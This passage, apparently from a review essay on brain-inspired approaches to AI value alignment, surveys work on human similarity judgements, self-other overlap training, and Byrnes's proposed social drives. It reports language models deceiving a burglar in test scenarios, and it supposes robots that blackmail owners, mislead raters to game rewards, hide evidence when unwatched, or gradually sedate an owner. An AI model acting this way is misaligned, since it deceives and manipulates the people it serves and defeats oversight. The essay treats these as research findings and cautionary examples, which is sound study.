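Fine-tuning on human judgements improved networks' match with people more than some larger changes to the training input did. The fine-tuned networks matched people considerably better than two of Google's Gemini models, which learned from both text and pictures. Networks trained on EcoSet, whose images reflect what people encounter, matched people poorly.

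Alignment also helped with ordinary recognition. When networks had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and rose 2.7-fold in the best case. On photographs chosen because they fool networks more than people, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These figures compare each network before and after fine-tuning, and the teacher had learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures. So some of the gain may have come from the teacher's wider knowledge instead of the human judgements.

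### What the two kinds of data cost

The *Friends* recordings took about 6 × 36 = 216 hours of scanning. Participants in the AligNet study were paid £7.70 for 330 new judgements, which took about 45 minutes. At that rate, the 4.7 million THINGS judgements would cost about £110,000 and take some 10,700 hours of people's time. If an hour of scanning costs £500, the *Friends* recordings would also cost about £110,000.

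The human judgements seem to have achieved more than the brain scans for the money spent. Networks trained on the judgements agreed with people about new pictures nearly as well as people agree with each other, while training on the *Friends* scans improved predictions of brain activity by a few hundredths. A judgement also directly records which things a person considers alike, whereas a scan mixes this information with noise and other brain activity. A teacher model trained on the judgements can then label millions more triplets without further human work. But one project used pictures and the other used sound, and their tests differed. A fair comparison would fine-tune one copy of a network on scans and another on judgements of the same items.

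### Scans of people judging moral scenarios

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people who had read about harmful, impure or neutral acts and rated how wrong each one was. Some models learned only from ETHICS, a collection of questions about whether an action is morally acceptable, and others learned from both ETHICS and the scans, so the study included a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

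The table gives average results for three of the models, with brain scores as correlations.

| Model | Brain score before | Brain score after ETHICS and scans | Accuracy after ETHICS alone | Accuracy after ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Adding the scans didn't significantly raise the brain scores or consistently improve accuracy. Accuracy varies widely from run to run, and DeBERTa's average for ETHICS alone comes from only three runs, so even its apparent 11-point drop may be due to chance.

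Karpov and colleagues used the brain's visual regions as a control, because moral training shouldn't improve predictions there. The models predicted activity in the regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in these visual regions, so the brain scores may have had little to do with morality. The models' representations didn't become more like people's, so the experiment couldn't test whether humanlike moral representations would improve moral judgement. Karpov and colleagues think that larger sets of scans are needed. Even a success wouldn't have shown that the models held human values, only that they represented them.

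### Borrowing an idea from empathy

Another approach uses a general finding about the brain and needs no human recordings. Some neuroscientists think that empathy depends on self-other overlap, meaning that a person's brain represents other people's experiences partly as it represents that person's own. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than usual in a region involved in empathy, and people with psychopathic traits show less when they see others in pain.

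Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create self-other overlap in three language models. In the scenario for their main test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks where it is. They count an answer as deceptive if the model directs Bob to the room with a cheap object.

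The training used pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they concerned. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The loss is the average squared difference between the activity the two prompts produce in one layer. If a layer has two units, with activities of 1.0 and 0.4 for the first prompt and 0.6 and 0.2 for the second, the loss is (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10.

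The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers. The last two columns show the results after training for two scenarios with different stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. Before training, all three models deceived Bob at least 98 per cent of the time in these scenarios.

| Model | Before | When asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
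| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

These are large effects, and the two bigger models also became honest in the new scenarios. Their scores on a general test of ability fell only slightly, from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5. But empathy may not explain the results. A model that suggests a room to itself has no reason to name the wrong one, so training it to treat Bob's request the same way is close to training it to give Bob the right answer. Ordinary fine-tuning on honest answers might have worked as well, but Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method only with asking the model to be honest, which involves no training.

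Vaiana responded on LessWrong to criticism of the missing comparison, arguing that the paper set out to establish whether the method could remove deception under these conditions and didn't claim it was better than others. That is a fair defence of the paper, but without the comparison nobody can credit the result to a brain-like feature. The overlap measurements are inconclusive too. Gemma's deception fell by about 90 percentage points while the researchers' usual measure of overlap didn't change, although a second measure, taken in other parts of the network, increased.

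A simulation by the same researchers raises a similar doubt. One agent had information about which of two landmarks was the goal, and received a reward for luring a second agent to the wrong one. After overlap training, it behaved much like an agent never rewarded for deceiving, even though the reward for luring remained. But the training made its activity similar whether or not the other agent was nearby, so it may have stopped deceiving because it responded less to the other agent, rather than because of anything like empathy.

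Other methods reduce deception without drawing on neuroscience. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting a Llama model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty raised its score on an honesty test from 53.6 to as much as 81.2 per cent. In *Deception in Dialogue*, training language models with rewards, known as reinforcement learning, made them 77.6 per cent less deceptive in conversation than other models. Neither paper used the burglar scenario, so these figures can't be used to tell which method works best.

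Reducing deception doesn't always make a system more humanlike, since many people would lie to a burglar. Critics also worry that a system with too much overlap would confuse other people's wants with its own. The language models mostly avoided a similar confusion about beliefs in a simple test. They were asked where Bob thought an object was, in a scenario where they had seen it somewhere else. Two models were always right and the third was right 95 per cent of the time. But the test didn't cover wants. A household robot that needs only electricity, and treats its owner's needs as the same, might offer her a charging cable when she is hungry.

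## Whether humanlike concepts make human values easier to learn

Fine-tuning on human judgements can make a network group things much as people do. Several researchers think that such a network would also learn human values more easily. Their argument has four steps:

1. People express values in terms of concepts. "Don't betray a confidence" is no use to a machine that can't tell which acts are betrayals.
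2. Nobody can rate every possible act, so the machine has to extend a limited number of human judgements to new cases.
3. A learner extends a judgement to whatever it represents as similar.
4. A learner with different similarities from people's will therefore extend some judgements to the wrong cases, even if every judgement it received was correct.

The third step seems to apply to people as well as machines. In simulations for *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024), students sometimes learned more from a less accurate teacher who shared their representations than from a more accurate one who didn't. When machines taught human students, the students learned more from a machine whose representations were closer to theirs than from another with the same error rate, unless that rate was too high.

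### Three actions and two sets of similarities

Suppose the household robot has learned how acceptable two actions are, on a scale from −10 to 10. Telling a neighbour about the owner's fall, which the owner asked it to keep secret, scores −8. Showing the neighbour a photograph of the owner's garden scores 4. The neighbour now asks to see a letter that the owner keeps locked in a drawer, and the robot has to estimate how acceptable showing it would be.

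A standard method called Gaussian process regression starts from a guess of 0 and calculates:

estimate = [s₁(y₁ − c y₂) + s₂(y₂ − c y₁)] / (1 − c²)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two known scores, s₁ and s₂ are the new action's similarities to the two known actions, and c is the similarity of the known actions to each other. The terms with c keep the robot from counting the same evidence twice when the known actions are alike. The table shows the result for two sets of invented similarities.

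| | Humanlike robot | Distorted robot |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the letter and telling the secret | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Showing the letter and showing the photograph | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Telling the secret and showing the photograph | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Estimate for showing the letter | −6.2 | 2.8 |

The humanlike robot treats the letter like the secret, because both actions betray a confidence. It gets [0.8 × (−8.8) + 0.2 × 5.6] / 0.96 ≈ −6.2. The distorted robot treats the letter like the photograph, perhaps because both involve holding up a piece of paper. It gets [0.2 × (−8.8) + 0.8 × 5.6] / 0.96 ≈ 2.8 and shows the neighbour the letter.

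An error in c does less damage here. If the humanlike robot overestimated c as 0.5, its estimate would be −8.5, which is too severe, but it would still keep the drawer shut. The distorted robot could learn the right answer if somebody rated the letter itself. Distorted similarities therefore make values slower to learn and mistakes more likely along the way, but they don't make learning impossible.

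### Teaching human ratings to agents

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used this kind of formula to predict that a learner's error will grow steadily as its similarity judgments move further from its teacher's. They also predicted that mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones will do more harm than equally large mistakes about how the old ones relate to each other.

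In the proof, a learner's error is the distance between its estimate and the one it would make if it shared the teacher's similarity judgements. The proof therefore assumes that people's approval follows their similarity judgements. This assumption needs evidence, because stealing a cup of coffee and paying for one are alike in many respects, yet most people approve only of paying.

The first experiments were simulations with 50 actions, each with a morality score from −3 to 3. Each agent received a table of similarities between the actions. It repeatedly chose an action, received a reward close to that action's score, and updated its reward estimates. The researchers calculated the perfectly aligned agent's table from the true scores. For the other agents, they first replaced some of the scores with random ones.

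In more than 2,300 runs with three learning methods, agents with more accurate tables earned higher rewards (correlations of 0.65 to 0.75), took fewer immoral actions (−0.70 to −0.80), and needed fewer rounds to learn to choose the best action reliably (−0.61 to −0.74). Agents with very inaccurate tables did worse than a baseline that ignored similarities, so badly distorted concepts can be worse than none. But the simulations were almost bound to favour alignment, because a table made from the morality scores shows which actions are equally good.

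The main experiment avoided this problem by collecting similarity ratings and value ratings from different people. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and asking a police officer for directions. Another 200 rated the 50 actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, and 20 people rated each quality. The qualities included morality, fairness and honesty, but also popularity and difficulty.

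Each agent used fixed similarities from one of 20 language models. Their correlation with the human similarities ranged from only 0.06 to 0.40. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose from ten actions drawn from one half of the set and received a reward close to the average human rating. After these rounds, it chose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

The table shows how strongly alignment with human similarities correlated with the agents' results for six of the qualities. A "bad" action is one that people rated below 50.

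| Quality | Average reward while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average reward on new actions | Bad actions among new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

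On new actions, better-aligned agents earned higher rewards for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suspect depends too much on each person's abilities. Alignment on the similarities between old and new actions mattered most, as the theory predicted. For morality, alignment on those pairs alone correlated at 0.77 with the reward on new actions, compared with 0.50 for pairs of old actions.

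The evidence about learning speed is weaker. Every agent in this experiment had 1,000 rounds, so the closest measure of speed is the average reward during learning. Its correlations with alignment were all below 0.4.

The results for harmful choices during learning are mixed. For morality, compassion, loyalty and integrity, better-aligned agents took slightly more bad actions, meaning those rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that these agents took more actions rated just below 50 but far fewer rated near 0. Counting bad actions is a crude measure of harm, since an action rated 48 counts as much as one rated 2. The agents' higher average rewards also suggest that they did less harm overall.

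Language models differ in many ways, so something other than humanlike similarities might have helped the better-aligned agents. To check this, the researchers gradually blended each model's table with the human one, and performance improved for every model. They also built a table that treated actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths. An agent using this table took about 594 bad actions while learning morality, compared with 38 for one using the human table. When the reward depended on description length instead, the length table did better during learning, but not on new actions. Humanlike similarities therefore help agents learn human ratings in particular, rather than just any reward.

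The benefit was much smaller for nine language models that chose actions themselves after reading a list of earlier actions and their rewards. Most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, and the correlation between alignment and average reward was 0.10. Developers had already trained these models extensively on human preferences, which left little room for improvement.

### How one value spreads to others

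The agents with similarity tables had to generalise along the similarities the researchers gave them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models generalise along similarities without being given them. They fine-tuned four models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, and measured how the training changed each model's support for 66 values in written dilemmas. If a model sided with a value in 60 per cent of cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the training had closed (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 50 per cent of the gap to 100 per cent.

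The researchers used similarity to the trained value to try to predict which other values would change. Similarity in the models' internal activity while applying the values had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual changes, compared with only 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions. The models apparently generalised along similarities that aren't obvious from reading the list of values. The highest possible correlation for such a method was about 0.89, so much of the pattern remains unexplained.

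Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Their own experiment supports the third step of the argument but doesn't test the fourth, because they didn't compare the models' similarities with people's.

### Whether shared concepts have to come first

Machines can also learn values by watching what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer works out which reward function would make a person's behaviour sensible. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that this fails if the observer ignores how the person understands the situation.

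In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building, and she doesn't know it is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. Suppose an observer starts by considering both preferences equally likely, and assumes that people who know they can reach both places choose their favourite 95 per cent of the time. If the observer also assumes that Alice knows the building is unlocked, it becomes 95 per cent confident that she prefers fast food. If it allows a 60 per cent chance that she doesn't know, its confidence rises only to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.62) ≈ 61 per cent.

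Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the reward that such a mistake can cost:

cost ≤ γ R d / (1 − γ)²

R is the largest possible reward for one step, and d measures the mismatch between how the world responds to actions and how the person thinks it does. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ. Suppose R is 1 and d is 0.1. If γ is 0.5, the limit on the loss is 0.2 out of a possible total reward of 2. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 out of a possible 10. A small misunderstanding can therefore matter far more when plans are long, although the actual loss may be far below the limit.

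The researchers tested the idea in simulated mazes, with shortcuts in place of the unlocked building. A program that accounted for whether the person had noticed the shortcuts inferred the right preference even when the person hadn't, while a program that ignored this inferred the wrong one with high confidence. When 100 people did the same task, 70 per cent got the hard case right and at least 98 per cent got each of the other three right. Their answers correlated with the first program's at 0.97 and the second's at 0.76, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The researchers had also told the first program which feature a person might overlook, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless such features.

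Rane and colleagues conclude that concepts must be aligned before values can be. Their experiment supports a weaker claim. The successful program represented the shortcuts correctly and allowed for the possibility that the person hadn't noticed them, so it didn't share the person's concepts.

The same is true of an example in *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024). A young child thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one containing the same amount, so the child and an adult may disagree about how to share the juice even if both want to be fair. But the adult can understand the child's mistake and pour the juice into matching glasses. Likewise, a machine may only need to be able to represent human concepts, not use them for everything, which would give a company less reason to copy the cortex.

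However, a machine needs more than the right words. *Concept Alignment* describes an image classifier that had learned to label the snow behind the animals "wolf". *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023) points out that two agents can reach the same conclusion through different representations. A robot could therefore agree with people in every case they tested and still make the wrong choice about the letter.

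### Predicting approval from text

Language models can already predict many human values well without a body or a copy of the cortex. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted the average American rating of how appropriate the behaviour was more accurately than any of 555 participants. Three later models did better than 96 to 98.7 per cent of the participants.

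The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to estimate the average rating, while participants gave their own opinions. The models also made similar mistakes to one another. One of GPT-4.5's mistakes was to rate waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0 out of 9, when the human average was 7.7.

Models predict human moral judgements less accurately when people disagree. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo (2025) tested models on 1,618 real moral dilemmas and found that they reproduced human judgements only where people strongly agreed. Larger models may improve on this only slowly. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that making a model ten times larger reduces the distance between its moral preferences and people's by about 21 per cent. At that rate, a model would have to be roughly a thousand times larger to halve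 the distance.

### Predicting approval but pursuing something else

A system that plans has to predict the results of its actions and score those results. It can use accurate knowledge of human values to make the predictions even if the scores don't depend on those values. Suppose the robot's reward function counts only subscription renewals. The robot could hint to its owner that her daughter might hear about the fall unless she renews. This threat works only if the robot can predict how humiliated the owner would feel, so better concepts would make the robot more effective at blackmail.

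The experiments by Wynn and colleagues can't rule this out, because the researchers chose human ratings as the agents' reward, and humanlike similarities only helped the agents estimate those ratings. In the worked example, the same similarities would serve the opposite goal equally well. If telling the secret scored 8 and showing the photograph scored −4, the humanlike robot's estimate for showing the letter would be 6.2 instead of −6.2. A robot rewarded for betraying confidences would learn to recognise new opportunities to do so just as quickly. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that people could use humanlike representations to teach harmful values, and call them "helpful (although not sufficient)".

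The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar point about evolution in a 2017 research agenda, quoted in the essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. People can understand that sex evolved to be pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but this doesn't make them object to contraceptives. Understanding where a goal comes from doesn't make someone adopt it, so the values people hold need another source, such as innate drives.

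Asking a system about its values is also a poor way to find out what they are. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten language models a standard questionnaire about values and 3,000 everyday problems from Reddit. When the researchers named a value, the four models tested this way picked the matching action 88.7 per cent of the time on average. But the correlation between the values that the ten models reported in the questionnaire and the values behind their choices was only about 0.3. People were also inconsistent, with a correlation of about 0.4.

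For two models in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), the correlation between the values they stated and the values shown in their choices was negative, at −0.12 and −0.32. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked about their values but put it first in their choices. That mismatch might be good for the household robot's owner, whose privacy would get more weight than the model's stated values suggest. However, both studies used written scenarios, so even the models' choices are only indirect evidence of what they would do with real power over someone's life.

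### Specifying and checking a goal

Humanlike concepts can be useful even in a system that doesn't hold human values. The essay on value misspecification separates specifying a goal from making a system pursue it. It argues that MIRI's researchers used to present both as difficult, and that GPT-4 showed specifying a goal to be easier than they had thought. Nobody could write a rule that covers every possible betrayal, but a developer can describe an outcome to a language model, ask whether it is good, and use the answer as part of another system's reward.

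This requires a model whose judgements people can obtain and inspect. A system that understands human values might still lie about them or say nothing. MIRI's researchers, as the essay paraphrases them, reply that getting a system to care about human values was always by far the harder problem. The two positions are compatible, because an easier way to specify the goal doesn't solve the problem of getting a system to pursue it.

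In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth distinguishes whether a powerful learner would form a concept of human values from whether training would lead the system to use it. He estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that AI turns out aligned in this way, without any special method.

A system with humanlike concepts may still learn the wrong goal, because it also has a concept of what people will say they approve of. Suppose people rate 1,000 of a robot's actions, and the robot misleads them into giving the wrong rating in 20 cases. The goal of doing what is good for its owner fits 980 of the ratings, while the goal of getting a good rating fits all 1,000. Training would tend to favour the second goal, and a more humanlike concept of the owner's good wouldn't change that.

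Builders who recognise both concepts can at least design tests to tell them apart. For instance, they could let the robot break a cup when nobody is watching and see whether it hides the pieces. If they can find the two concepts in the network, they can also suppress each one separately and see which suppression changes the robot's decision.

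## Building human social drives into an AI

A robot can understand its owner's wishes and still pursue something else, so a company that wants its robot to hold human values has to choose the reward function carefully. One option is to imitate the human brain's reward function, which includes innate social drives that make other people's happiness and approval rewarding in themselves. Byrnes, a research fellow at the Astera Institute, has spent years trying to work out how these drives operate and whether a machine could have them.

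### A copied cortex without copied drives

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch, including the cortex, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It sends rewards to the learning subsystem and also produces some reactions directly, such as goosebumps in the cold.

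Byrnes sorts possible steering rules into three groups. The first contains the few that intelligence probably requires, such as curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to human speech. The second contains the other human drives, such as compassion, guilt and the fear of spiders. The third contains anything else a programmer might invent, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance.

He expects developers who copy the brain's learning system to add curiosity, because the machine won't learn well without it, and then a reward for something like increasing a bank balance, because that is easy to program and gives good results at first. He expects them to leave out compassion, because nobody knows how the brain produces it and a machine can be capable without it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that a superintelligent AI would by default lie, cheat and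 steal whenever that served its goals.

Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence doesn't require compassion is high-functioning sociopaths. They can plan elaborate projects and correctly answer questions about honour and justice, but ethics doesn't motivate them. He bases this partly on a couple of people he has known well. He also notes that sociopaths have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. Sociopaths therefore show that someone with unusual social drives can be intelligent, but not that a learner with no social drives would become intelligent.

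Some advocates of brain-inspired AI think that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for developing humanlike abilities. If they are right, developers will have to build in such drives to achieve those abilities, which would make a callous AI less likely. But a drive to attend to people could help an AI learn even if it had no drive to care about them, just as swindlers can pay close attention to victims they don't care about.

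The brain researcher Jeff Hawkins divides the brain much as Byrnes does but is less worried. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins argues that reverse-engineering the cortex is safe because a cortex alone has no goals, just as a map has none. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. Companies want robots that act, so they will attach some kind of steering system, and the danger depends on which kind they choose.

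Copying only part of the brain could be less safe than copying all of it or none of it. A complete digital copy of a kind person's brain would presumably keep that person's kindness, and a machine designed from scratch might be orderly enough for its builders to prove how it will behave. A machine with a copied learning system and invented drives may have neither advantage, because its builders copied mechanisms they don't fully understand and left out the ones that produce kindness. However, today's networks don't come with proofs of safety even when they owe little to the brain, because engineers don't design their weights.

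### How an innate circuit could find a learned concept

To add compassion, a builder has to connect a fixed reward rule to a concept the machine learns later. Evolution faced the same problem, because people learn the concept "she is upset" during their lifetimes, and the genome can't identify in advance which connections in the cortex will store it. Yet some innate circuit has to respond when that concept becomes active. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes how this could happen.

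Fear of spiders is a simpler case. The brainstem has crude detectors that work without learning, and one of them responds to small scuttling shapes by tensing the body and drawing attention to the spider. A separate circuit learns to predict this tension from activity in the cortex, using the body's actual reaction to correct its predictions. After a few encounters, the cortical pattern for "spider" triggers the reaction by itself, so a person tenses when told there is a spider behind them.

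The shift of attention is essential. Without it, if the person was daydreaming about a singer when the spider appeared, the circuit might learn to predict tension from thoughts of the singer.

Other people's feelings are harder, because no sense organ reports them. Byrnes suggests that the brain reuses what it has learned about its own feelings:

1. While a child attends to her own body, a predictor learns which cortical patterns accompany her own pleasure or distress.
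2. Innate detectors for faces, voices and movement produce a signal that means "this is a person". Through learning, merely thinking about someone comes to produce it too.
3. The signal briefly cuts off attention to her own body. Any pattern for a feeling that is now active in her cortex reflects how the other person seems to feel.
4. The predictor responds to that pattern as usual, but stops learning for a moment, so the child's own calm body doesn't teach it that the pattern was wrong.
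5. The steering subsystem receives "person" and "distress" together, and treats the distress as the other person's.

The reward then depends on whether the other person is a friend and on how much the encounter matters. In simplified form:

reward = a × f × p

Here p is how good the other person seems to feel, from −1 to 1; f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend; and a is how important the encounter is, from 0 to 1. If a friend looks miserable, with p at −0.5, f at 0.8 and a at 0.5, the reward is −0.2, which motivates the child to help. If an enemy looks equally miserable, f is −0.8 and the reward is +0.2, so the same circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

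Byrnes argues that the same circuit also produces the wish to be liked. Eye contact activates it strongly, and someone making eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. As a result, the largest rewards often come from other people's feelings about oneself. A person whose circuit responds mainly to eye contact would grow up caring more about admiration, while one whose circuit also responds to a stranger's voice across the room would develop relatively more compassion.

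Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but much less so about the social circuit, which he calls "oversimplified at best". He can't say which cells produce the "person" signal, though he suggests looking for them by tracing where the brainstem's face detector sends its output. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped companions they were friendly with, but concedes that the rats might just find hearing a happy squeak rewarding. The theory shows that an innate rule could in principle respond to a learned concept, but we don't know whether the human brain does it this way.

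### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In July 2026, Byrnes applied the theory to AI in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. In his scenario, a team has already built a powerful machine with a brain-like learning system. The machine ruthlessly pursues its reward, and the team asks him what reward function to write instead. Other teams are at most a year or two behind, so there is little time to find an answer.

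He starts from two rewards. Sympathy reward makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Approval reward makes it rewarding when friends feel good about the machine and unpleasant when they feel bad about it. He would leave out the versions for enemies, which make people enjoy a rival's misery or pick fights, by fixing f at a value above zero in the formula. But if the machine recognises feelings in others by briefly simulating them, removing spite might make it worse at recognising spite in people.

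Sympathy reward alone would be dangerous in a powerful machine. If the household robot cared only about its owner's pleasure, it could achieve its goal by keeping her permanently drugged. Byrnes expects approval reward to counteract this. He argues that in people, the wish for approval grows into pride in being honest and helpful, and into respect for what others want. Such pride doesn't require an audience, because people can be moved by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody can manipulate a cartoon character into approving.

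The builder also has to influence what the machine takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In one, the friends Bob most admires love wine, so he takes it up to win their approval. In the other, Bob loves wine first, then comes to admire other people who love it, and becomes proud of being like them.

The first route seems risky for a machine because it would earn rewards for merely seeming honest, as with the misled ratings described earlier. Byrnes prefers the second route. He would give the machine an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hopes these would develop into pride in finding and sharing the truth. The machine's first job would be to study the danger from superintelligent AI and tell people what their options are.

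Byrnes's evidence for this step is mostly his own temperament, which is a weak basis for a design. He thinks his dislike of confusion explains why he is so scrupulous about honesty. But many people enjoy solving puzzles and still lie, so delight in understanding must combine with something else to produce honesty. Byrnes suggests a kind of cross-talk between a person's own enthusiasm and their thoughts about what others feel, but says he is unsure of the details.

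### What builders would have to install

The proposal needs three ingredients, and Byrnes lists possible ways to supply each of them.

| What the machine needs | How builders might supply it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human emotions that the reward code can locate | Give the machine similar emotions of its own, or let it watch people and then find the concepts in its network | Nobody has a complete model of human emotions, and the concepts may change as the machine learns |
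| A habit of using these concepts when it thinks about people | Add detectors for faces and voices, and reward it for attending to people | The detectors may miss some people or respond to things that aren't people |
| Experiences that trigger the two rewards | Show it videos of people for sympathy, and let it talk with people for approval | It may learn to flatter |

The reward code can respond to distress only if the robot's network has a distinct representation of it. If builders can find that representation, they can make the owner's distress unpleasant for the robot. Humanlike concepts would then help builders give the robot humanlike motives, though the motives would still come from the reward code.

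Engineers can already build detectors for human speech. Software could also recognise particular people in video, which would let builders choose whose approval the AI is designed to seek. But Byrnes only sketches the emotional concepts and the reward circuit, and he offers no working system that combines all three ingredients.

Neuroscience could help by inferring the brain's reward functions from data instead of theory. Researchers could look for the rewards that best explain people's choices, train networks on candidate rewards to see which produce similar behaviour, and compare species with different social lives. This would take far more recordings of natural social behaviour than scientists have, and AI's computing power has been growing faster than neuroscientists' ability to record brains. Researchers would also have to choose which drives to copy, because human drives lead people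 to favour those close to them and to fight wars.

### How the drives could fail

Byrnes warns that the machine could care about the wrong things. A robot that recognises people by their faces and voices might feel nothing for a patient who can't move or speak, or it might spend household money on making a teddy bear comfortable. Better detectors would reduce such mistakes but might not eliminate them, because the drives themselves can distort judgement. Sharing someone's suffering is unpleasant, so people have a motive to stop seeing the sufferer as someone who matters. A machine with sympathy reward would have the same motive.

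He also worries that decency depends on roughly equal power. Suppose someone would gain 1 point from a lie and lose 100 if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5 points, so the lie is not worth telling. For a machine so clever that the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.001 points, and the fear of getting caught no longer restrains it.

Byrnes argues both sides of whether his own honesty depends on the risk of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that it does. But he feels the same shame when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest matters more to him than punishment does, and that such pride could survive a great imbalance of power,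 but only with the right kind of AI design.

History is a stronger reason than one man's introspection to doubt that human social instincts would make an AI behave well. Many of the people who took part in slavery and genocide presumably had ordinary social instincts. Some persuaded themselves that the victims weren't fully human, and others went along because they feared for their own families. Ordinary instincts seem to produce good behaviour mainly in societies that already reward it, and an AI might have no peers to keep it in check. Byrnes would modify the instincts before installing them, which might remove some of the causes of bad behaviour, but human experience would then be a poorer guide to how the AI would behave.

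A third danger is that one drive will gradually defeat another. The robot might want both to give its owner as much pleasure as possible and to respect her wishes. It could offer her a mild sedative, wait until she was used to it, and then suggest a slightly stronger one. It would gradually change her wishes so that it never had to act against them. Byrnes answers that a machine proud of respecting people could notice this pattern and object to it, just as it would object to drugging her by force.

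He adds that a very weak sympathy reward would have no effect and an extremely strong one would override everything else, so some strength in between should be about right. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive. The safe range might be very narrow, or it might shift as the machine gains power, and nobody knows where it lies.

Both continuing and stopping the robot's training carry risks. If people keep labelling its actions as honest or dishonest, and the robot keeps adjusting its reactions to match, some labels will eventually be wrong, perhaps because the robot has learned to fool the people who give them. If the training stops, the robot's understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions may no longer fit its new concepts. Byrnes leans towards continuing to update, mainly because human societies do so too.

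He says of his favourite version of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", and prefers it only because the alternatives he can think of seem worse. He would next study how innate drives of different strengths lead to different personalities, such as why some people are sincerely interested in the truth while others mainly want to tell people what they want to hear.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether so much imitation is necessary. It argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually encounters. A robot that reliably refused to deceive or drug its owner would meet this standard even if it felt neither pride nor compassion. This standard is easier to meet, but it doesn't remove the problem of the sedative. The essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that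 its scruples permit.

### Learning to care about other people's options

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, is more optimistic about building altruism into a machine. He set out his plan in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), where LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". He expects any machine that grows up among other agents to learn what they want, because it has to predict their behavior. The remaining task is to connect this knowledge to the machine's own goals.

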